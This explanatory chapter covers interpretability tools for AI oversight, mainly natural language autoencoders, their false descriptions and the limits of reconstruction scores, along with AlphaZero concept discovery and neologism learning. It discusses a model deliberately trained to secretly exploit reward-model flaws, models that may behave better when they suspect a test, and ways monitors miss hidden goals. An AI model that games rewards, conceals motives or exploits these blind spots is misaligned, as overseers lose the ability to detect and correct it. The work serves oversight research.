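A question can also give away the answer it expects. If an auditor asks whether a model believes its user is Russian, an oracle can say "yes" simply because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, a verbalizer $V$ that turns an activation into a short English text and a reconstructor $R$ that turns the text back into an activation. If $h$ is the original activation and $z$ the text, the two parts learn together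 to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h - R(z)\|^2\,\big], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Each autoencoder reads a single layer, which in most of these experiments is about two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer is a full copy of the model under study, and the activation enters it in place of a word. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from. The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, after scaling all activations to length 1.

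To make results comparable between models, the researchers convert the loss into the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the rebuilt ones at 0.15 from the originals, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

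Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it is a copy of the model and has never been given an activation in place of a word. Training therefore began with a warm start, using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

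Reinforcement learning takes over from there. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each receives the reward

$$r = -\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

Training makes the descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. By the end of training, the autoencoders for three Claude models had reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

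The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To the extent that the words keep their usual meanings, they do so because of the warm start and the penalty.

This design avoids one problem with the SmartVault's reporter. Nobody rates the descriptions, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for saying what people expect to hear. But the warm start brings some of the problem back. Claude saw only the snippets when it wrote the summaries, so the verbalizer begins by imitating an intelligent reader's guess about what the model is thinking, which is close to what a human simulator does.

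### Rhymes, tests and a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude began the second line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. To find out whether Claude was using this plan, the researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and so on. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude along the difference between the two results. When the steering was strong enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled.

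This is evidence that Claude used the concept, which is a stronger claim than that a description fits the activation. The direction also came from ordinary English words, so a person who read only the edited text could have predicted the new rhyme.

Overseers can also use verbalizers in safety testing to check whether a model suspects a test, since such a model may behave better than it otherwise would. The researchers had the verbalizer describe Claude's internal state at 50 random positions in its side of each transcript. They counted the transcript as test-aware if another model found a reference to testing in at least one description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports signs of awareness in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although Claude never voiced any suspicion in those runs. The figure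 was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1 percent in real conversations from users who had allowed their data to be used for training.

The percentages are useful mainly for comparing sets of transcripts. Sampling more positions would raise them, and in a blackmail test the verbalizer detected less suspicion than Claude had openly expressed.

In another experiment, an auditing agent had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Researchers had taught a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 about supposed flaws in the reward models that score AI replies, then trained it to exploit those flaws secretly. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to an invented study, reward models give such recipes higher scores. Anthropic reports that the agent found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it had the autoencoder, without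 access to the data used to implant the motive. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

That is an improvement, but an auditor with this tool would still miss the motive at least five times out of six. The result also depended on the layer. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer often included particular quirks, such as the chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

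Outside researchers have found further signs that the texts follow the structure of the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested four released autoencoders on word arithmetic such as "king − man + woman". The researchers added and subtracted the three words' activations and gave the verbalizer the result, which doesn't correspond to any text the model had processed. The description named the word that completes the analogy, here "queen", 80 to 87 percent of the time, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. So the verbalizer can describe combinations that weren't in its training data, at least for concepts that have a common word.

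### High scores from false descriptions

The descriptions also contain many invented details. The description at the couplet's line break included a quotation about "my white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model check the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about passages of ordinary text. It judged 64 percent of the claims about a passage's theme accurate, compared with 28 percent of claims about particular people, places or works and 24 percent of claims about finer details. For instance, the verbalizer described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

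These claims are all about the input text, so anyone can check them. If the verbalizer gets most of the details in a passage wrong, there is little reason to trust the details it gives about the model's reasoning, since nobody has the correct answers to compare them with.

A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that a higher FVE does not bring more accurate claims. One autoencoder was trained in the usual way, and another from a warm start in which Claude had deliberately written false descriptions. The first autoencoder's FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70 during training, while its share of plausible claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent. The second's FVE rose from 0.33 to 0.68, but 99.3 percent of its claims were still implausible at the end.

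This may be partly because the false descriptions nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and that word matters a lot for reconstruction. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the paragraph about the end of the passage reached 0.67. Claude's false claims may also have varied with the passage regularly enough for the reconstructor to learn which falsehoods went with which activations. The researchers also added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. Training removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information. Training therefore removes text that doesn't help reconstruction but leaves false text that does.

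The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either of these, but its claims were much more accurate. The models and their training differed in many ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that an autoencoder with a higher FVE isn't necessarily more truthful.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tracked the same trade-off during training on three open models. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude autoencoders. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. The descriptions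 were still informative, since another language model that saw only the description could pick the passage's continuation from ten candidates about 97 to 99 percent of the time.

The reason FVE can't measure shared concepts is that it only compares activations with activations. Suppose an autoencoder works perfectly, and someone changes the verbalizer so that it writes "the diamond is gone" wherever it used to write "the diamond is safe", and the other way round. If $\pi$ is this swap, the new parts are

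$$V'(h) = \pi(V(h)), \qquad R'(z) = R(\pi^{-1}(z))$$

and therefore $R'(V'(h)) = R(V(h))$. The rebuilt activations are the same as before, and so is the FVE, but a person reading the text would now believe the opposite of the truth. Any other reversible recoding would leave the score unchanged too. FVE shows how much of an activation gets through the text, whatever the words mean to people.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to depend on peculiarities of wording. These tests are useful evidence, but they might not catch the swapped diamonds. "Le diamant a disparu" means the same as "the diamond is gone", and a reconstructor that misread one could misread the other in the same way. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026)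 also describes a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

FVE can also fail to reward text that is true and useful. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the reconstructor must return a single vector of length 1. If it returns "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Without the description, returning "right" gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 across the four directions, which also average 2. Writing "horizontal" therefore doesn't improve the verbalizer's score.

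Lek and colleagues' remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text. If the noise makes "right" and "up" equally likely, the word "horizontal" distinguishes them and earns a reward. In their three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. But the reward still concerns only the activations, so an unsupported claim can earn it.

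### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that there is a more basic problem than invented details. In their example, a verbalizer writes that a state is active on apologetic words, such as "sorry", and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim identifies the state and may be all that the reconstructor needs. If the second claim, about what the state does, adds nothing to the reconstruction, the verbalizer could leave it out, or write instead that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and get the same score.

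Šekrst and Geld accept that a claim about what a state does can affect the score. The activation when a model softens bad news may well differ from the activation when it quotes someone else's apology, and mentioning the softening would then help the reconstructor tell them apart. But the score depends on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, so a false claim that brought it equally close would score just as well.

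They contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude seemed to represent Texas internally before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This test could have refuted the account of what the Texas feature did if that account had been wrong.

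Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test fits the argument. They removed claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the passage did more damage than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right topic rather than to truth itself, and that true claims do best because they are closest. The test covered only claims about the passage, not claims about what a state does.

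Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared identifying an activation with telling a true account of it from a false one. The reconstructor, standing in for a human overseer, chose between two accounts of an activation. When the wrong account described a different conversation, the reconstructor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the wrong account differed from the right one only in a single false claim, it chose correctly 60.2 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. A human overseer would probably find the task harder, because the reconstructor could compare each account with the real activation.

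The experiment covers one released autoencoder and used the verbalizer's own text as the true account. These texts contain many false claims, so some of the comparisons may have been between two false accounts, which would move the result towards 50 percent. Still, Denamganaï has a good explanation for the result, which is that training compares the rebuilt activation with a single target and doesn't require the verbalizer to rule out a similar but false account. Adding comparisons with similar false accounts to the training might help.

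The developers don't claim that a good reconstruction proves a description true. They advise overseers to read descriptions for their themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several positions in the text, and confirm important findings by independent means. They followed this advice in their own case studies. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers then found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. In another case, they rigged a software tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude was relying on an answer it had worked out beforehand. A separate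 method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this interpretation.

Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where overseers need it least. Overseers can trace a language mix-up to its source in the training data, but if a model is hiding a goal or believes it is being tested, there may be no independent record to compare with the description.

To corroborate signs of test awareness in Claude, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use and also rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. After the rewriting, the signs decreased or stayed the same. Both results would also appear if the state represented "this prompt looks artificial" and Claude had no belief about being tested. The researchers also steered Claude with a vector built from prompts saying that a test was under way, and the signs increased. This connects the state more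 closely to testing, but adding the idea of a test to Claude's activations could make the verbalizer mention tests whether or not Claude believed it was in one. The evidence supports the claim that Claude represents something that distinguishes tests from real use, but leaves open whether that representation covers the same cases as the human concept of believing that one is being tested.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a further check that takes little work, extending the rabbit experiment. An overseer edits the part of a description that says what a state does, then rebuilds the activation from the edited description. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the reconstruction score did not support that part. If it changes, the overseer can steer the model along the difference between the two rebuilt activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. They would require this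 check in serious audits and label every untested claim about a state's role as a hypothesis.

Another of the developers' experiments shows the limits of this check. Claude was asked to name a random odd number but could see in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Claude along the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence that the verbalizer had captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering might have worked like an extra line in the prompt. In that case, the state affects the choice, but calling it a belief is still an interpretation.

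### Whose knowledge the text contains

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may draw on its own knowledge instead of the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first published in September 2025, showed that some popular tests don't reveal which source it used. In these tests, a verbalizer receives activations from a text that mentions, say, the United States, and has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model, with the original text and no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, both scored 0.64 on average, and with Ministral-8B, the text-only copy did better, by 0.68 to 0.61. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that the verbalizer has learned anything about the model beyond the text the model was reading.

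To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts about invented people, which no other model could know. Verbalizers without this training got none of the facts right. The researchers then trained only the verbalizer on the invented facts. It gave the "right" answers 12 to 50 percent of the time about a model that had never encountered the people, whereas a faithful translator would have scored close to zero.

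These were older kinds of verbalizer, and Karvonen and colleagues' oracles later did better on a version of the test with invented people but ordinary attributes, such as pizza. The warning still applies to the auditing experiment with Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers had made that verbalizer from the misaligned model itself, so it already contained information about the invented study on reward models. When it mentioned the study, it may have read the activation or repeated information it already contained. Either would help an auditor find the motive, but only reading the activation would help an overseer determine whether the motive influenced a particular reply.

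A verbalizer can also fail to mention something that it has read. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an activation oracle on each copy. One would expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf". For the copies that gave helpful clues and had trained only on the secret-word game, the results were the opposite:

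| Oracle's training | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| On the original model | 94% |
| On a copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| On a copy with the same secret word | 35% |

A probe could still read the concept from the oracle's own activations. Undoing the changes that training had made to some of the oracle's middle layers restored part of its ability to name the word. The effect was much weaker for copies that refused to discuss their secret. One possible reason for the blind spot is that the secret was present in every training example, so it never helped the oracle choose between answers.

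Natural language autoencoders may be open to a similar problem, because FVE measures only how well they reconstruct activations' differences from their average. If a model has a constantly active goal that leaves the same trace in every activation, the reconstructor can add that trace without any help from the text, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. The motive in the auditing experiment was easier to find in this respect, because it appeared mostly at particular points, especially where Claude's reply was about to begin. Nobody has measured how well these autoencoders report something that never varies, so overseers shouldn't treat a description that doesn't mention a goal as evidence that the model doesn't have one.

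### Beliefs that have no ready words

The invented attributes in Li and colleagues' test had names, but the verbalizer had never learned them. A concept with no name in any language should be even harder to translate, and a model with alien representations would have many such concepts.

A human translator can leave an untranslatable word in the original and add a note, but a verbalizer isn't trained to do this. Its training rewards it for helping the reconstructor and penalises it for straying from the style of the warm start, so it will write fluent English about any activation it receives. It might describe an unfamiliar concept in a roundabout way, which could be very helpful, but it would get the same reward for using an ordinary phrase to stand for the concept.

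For example, suppose the SmartVault's AI has an internal state that represents the unknown transistor effect it could use to corrupt the camera's memory. The verbalizer has no word for the effect. During training, it happens to write "a routine security log" when the state is active and "a routine maintenance log" when it isn't, and the reconstructor learns to tell these apart. The text preserves the distinction, which raises the FVE, but an overseer who reads the descriptions concludes that the AI is thinking about logs. Rewording the descriptions wouldn't expose the problem as long as the new versions still distinguished "security" from "maintenance".

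The overseer couldn't tell from the FVE if the verbalizer had left the state out altogether, either. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variation unexplained. Some of this may belong to concepts without words, but some may be noise, or familiar detail that didn't fit into a text of fewer than 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may also be "unverbalizable", meaning that a model can't put it into words even though other methods can detect it. In their example, a model has a backdoor, a hidden phrase that sets off bad behaviour, but may be unable to say what the phrase is. They don't know how much this limits their method.

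The overseer of the vault could still learn something by experiment. They could change "security" to "maintenance" in the description, rebuild the activation, and steer the AI along the difference. If the AI then treated the camera differently, they would know that the phrase stood for something important. They could then collect the situations in which it appears, try to work out what they have in common, and perhaps give the concept a new name. They would be using the verbalizer's English like the serial number of an unexplained feature, and learning what it means from the AI's behaviour. They would also need a reason to pick that phrase from thousands of others that looked equally harmless.

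## Concepts that a model has and people lack

Most oversight methods look inside a model for concepts people already have. Teaching people the model's concepts also increases the number they share, and imitative generalization tried to do this too. For example, an overseer who worked out by experiment what "a routine security log" stands for would have learned about a transistor effect that was new to science.

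In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk to alignment researchers, Kim (2023) draws two overlapping circles, H for the concepts people have and M for the concepts machines have. Kim is interested in M − H, the concepts only machines have, and gives the example of move 37, a famously surprising move that the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. Players can perhaps explain the move in hindsight, over several pages, but they don't know how to generalise it.

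### Unfamiliar and unusable concepts

Some concepts in M − H are unfamiliar, meaning that nobody has them yet but someone could learn to apply them to new cases. Others may be unusable, meaning that nobody could learn to apply them, however well they were taught.

Suppose the SmartVault's AI has a state that is active when a certain weighted sum of 4,000 sensor readings passes a threshold, and that no shorter rule approximates it. The overseers could write the rule down and have a computer use it to detect the concept. They would still lack the concept themselves, because nobody could look at a new scene and tell whether the rule holds, or work out what would follow if it did.

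Kim expects some machine concepts to be impossible for current human intelligence to understand. This is hard to establish for any particular concept, because people who fail to learn it may only need to be taught differently. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which people couldn't reliably infer a relational concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases once they had a definition that a program had learned. Someone who had tested people only with examples might have concluded that they couldn't use the concept.

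### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

The chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) showed that many human chess concepts could still be read from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 percent. The deeper layers might use concepts that people lack, or they might hold the familiar ones in a form that the researchers' method missed, as happened with a network trained on Othello.

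Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for unfamiliar concepts and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero combines a network that judges positions with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that the preferred line contains more of some concept, and looked for a direction $v$ in the activations along which it scores at least as high at every step:

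$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the inferior line. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and minimising it sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant detail. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because $v = 0$ would otherwise satisfy it. If the preferred line's activations were (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the inferior line's were (1, 2) and then (2, 1), the direction (1, 0) would satisfy the inequality at both steps, while (0, 1) would fail at the first. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

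This search uses no human labels, so it isn't limited to concepts that people have already thought of, but it misses any concept that isn't a direction. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61 percent against the weaker one.

Many of these directions represent ideas people already know, or fit only a single position. The first filter therefore tested whether a concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped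 it much less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on grandmasters' games and on AlphaZero's own games, and found the main directions in each set, $u^h$ and $u^a$. They then compared how well $k$ directions from each set could rebuild the concept:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_\beta \Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^k \beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^k \gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2$$

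A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games do better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters. "Novel" here means poorly represented in grandmasters' games, so a player might know such a concept but seldom get to use it.

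For oversight, the first filter is the more important limitation. It discards any concept that the student can't learn from examples, so the hardest concepts, including any unusable ones, never reach a person. We don't know how much of the 97.6 percent that the filter removes consists of these concepts, because it also removes noise and ideas the student already had. The student is a version of the same network as the teacher, so it may easily learn concepts that people couldn't.

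### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They first attempted four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last stage and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

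| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because their counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. With the larger standard error, the gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero.

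A bigger problem is that the grandmasters, unlike the AI students, had no control condition. Studying AlphaZero's lines may have taught them to look for strange moves in general, rather than any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players of this strength look for such moves anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated puzzles would have tested this explanation directly. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and with four per concept, one lucky guess changes a score by 25 percentage points. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It can't show whether the five concepts on which nobody improved were unusable or just needed more than four examples.

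In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to that same square. The pawn advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for two pieces worth six, and get a better position in the long run. Without the pawn advance, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king.

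The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of the four afterwards. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely, as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, and they concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. A chess player can use such a concept without being able to state it. An overseer who had learned to recognise a dangerous kind of plan in the same way could raise an alarm but would struggle to justify it to others.

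### Coining words for a model's concepts

A name would make such a concept easier to discuss. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for machine concepts, like chess players' "fork" and "pin". They accept that existing words could probably describe any concept at length. But people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houses, and they couldn't form the word "houseboat".

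A new word also discourages people from assuming that a model's concept is the same as the human one. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would label its concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, as a reminder that its boundary probably differs from the human concept's.

Their method also teaches the word to the model. A language model stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers add a new token $w$ and put it in prompts such as "Give me a $w$ answer". For each prompt $x$ they collect a reply that shows the concept, $y_c$, and one that doesn't, $y_r$. They then adjust only the new token's embedding, $E_w$:

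$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model favours $y_c$ over $y_r$. The rest of the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

To capture one of a model's own concepts, the researchers had Google's Gemma write several replies to each question and rate them. They trained a word, $\text{good}_M$, on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated replies. Gemma later gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to replies written to be "extremely $\text{good}_M$", and 3.2 to those written to be "extremely not $\text{good}_M$". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not $\text{good}_M$", it refused on safety grounds. Gemma had often rated refusals lowest, so the word had captured something real, though modest, about its standard.

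### Asking the model for a definition

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and single-sentence answers, and then asked Gemma what the words meant. They put a dozen questions about each word to Gemma, and a second model condensed the answers into a definition. To check the definition, they replaced the word with it in the prompt and measured whether the replies changed in the same way. They report each effect as a share of the gap between Gemma's ordinary replies and the training examples:

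$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{training score} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

On average, the trained words closed 92 percent of the gap and the definitions closed 83 percent. The best single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested closed only 39 percent. Gemma could often put into words what a new embedding did, even though none of the training examples described the concepts.

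But this check uses a model as the reader, and models and people can read the same words differently. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for its single-sentence word. Few people would know what "a lack answer" is, but asking for one cut Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average. It also cut the median reply from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that a model asked about a new word occasionally makes up further words.

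A definition that people can read may also pass a test for the wrong reason. Part of the definition of Gemma's wrong-answer word was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. The definition closed 127 percent of the gap, because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer. Someone relying on this definition wouldn't watch for fluent replies that get the facts wrong.

Researchers could avoid both problems by showing people the definition and some new replies, then asking which replies the model wrote in response to the word. This test would be close to the standard in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, which requires a machine to put what it has learned into a form that measurably improves human performance.

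The follow-up study also trained a word for a concept that people lack. A reply is "likely" in this sense if Gemini gives it a clearly higher probability than a reference reply. With the trained word in the prompt, Gemma produced such replies 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when it had only examples. The researchers didn't try to teach the concept to a person. Its definition fits in one sentence, but people may well be unable to use it, because applying it means calculating the probabilities that a large network would assign.

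### The cost of each concept

According to Kim, coaches spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching one new thing to players as strong as these grandmasters. The grandmasters in the study needed less time but still missed more than half of the final puzzles. If a model had 10,000 unfamiliar concepts and an expert needed a week to learn each, learning them all would take about 200 working years.

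The learners must also know enough already to grasp a new concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what they can't yet do alone but could do with help. This is why the chess study recruited champions. If a model designs proteins, perhaps only leading biochemists could learn its new concepts, and other overseers would have to trust their judgement.

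Models might help teach people these concepts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model keep track of what its user knows and adapt its explanations to that. This could make each concept easier to learn, but an overseer taught by the model under study would depend on that model's honesty. Tests like the chess puzzles offer some protection, because they compare the learner's answers with the model's behavior rather than its explanations.

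A listener at Kim's talk objected that, however many concepts people learn, the ones they still lack might be crucial for safety. Kim agreed that human and model concepts will never fully coincide, and said people have to choose what to learn. The vault's overseers could use steering to find unexplained states that change which plan the AI selects, and start with those. If one of these states turned out to be unusable, they could still train a probe to detect it and reject every plan that depended on it. They wouldn't know what they were rejecting, so they would probably lose some good plans too.

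## How much partial overlap would reduce the problem

Overseers would be better off understanding some of a model's concepts than none, even if people never learn the rest. How much better depends on which concepts are missing and how hard anyone searches among plans that involve them. Two calculations with invented numbers illustrate this.

### Labels saved

Suppose overseers want to find a model's version of "the diamond is in the vault", and it is one of a million yes-or-no features that the model already has. They label scenes and discard every feature that disagrees with a label. A feature that is wrong in more than a share $\epsilon$ of scenes survives one label with probability at most $1-\epsilon$. It survives $m$ labels with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon m}$. With $|H|$ candidates, the chance that any such feature survives is less than $|H|e^{-\epsilon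 m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01, about 1,840 labels are enough for the overseers to be 99 percent confident that every surviving feature is right in at least 99 percent of scenes.

Now suppose the model has no such feature, and the overseers have to define the concept using the model's other variables. The definition takes 10,000 bits, about the size of a 200-word text file in English. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ definitions of that length, so the formula gives about 694,000 labels. At a minute per label, the first task takes 31 hours and the second almost six years of full-time work. Real training may need far fewer labels in both cases, because it tends to find some definitions before others, so the comparison matters more than the totals.

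Many of the concepts that overseers need are compounds, and one missing component can remove most of the saving. Suppose "theft" combines five features, such as ownership and consent, under some yes-or-no rule. If the model has all five, overseers need about 9,600 labels to select them and the rule. If it has only four and the fifth needs a 10,000-bit definition, they need about 701,000 labels. Having four of the five features therefore saves almost nothing, unless the overseers can do without the fifth.

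Needing fewer labels doesn't remove the human simulator, because a feature for "people will believe the diamond is in the vault" fits the same labels. Even if 0.1 percent of the labelled scenes showed a trick that the labeller knew about and an ordinary viewer would miss, this feature would be wrong only in those scenes, well within the 1 percent tolerance. The overseers would need about 4,600 labels to have a 99 percent chance of including at least one such scene.

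*AI alignment*, a proposal for research on whether language models have natural abstractions, argues that if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, it would limit the difficulty of translation enough to avoid the hard case of eliciting latent knowledge in practice. The calculation supports the claim about translation difficulty, but whether the hard case would be avoided depends on whether training favours human simulators. The proposal calls for experiments on this question.

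There is some experimental evidence on how the degree of overlap affects learning. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, gave simple learning agents different ideas of which actions resemble each other. The agents chose actions, received a morality score for each, and used the scores to predict the value of actions they hadn't tried:

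$$\hat y = K_*^\top K^{-1} y$$

Here $y$ holds the scores received so far, $K$ the similarities among the actions already tried, and $K_*$ the similarities between those actions and new ones. After a single action, the prediction is similarity times score. Suppose an agent steals candy and scores −10. If it represents stealing a car as 0.9 similar, it predicts −9 and doesn't steal the car. If it represents the two as 0.1 similar, it predicts −1 and may have to steal the car to learn that this is worse.

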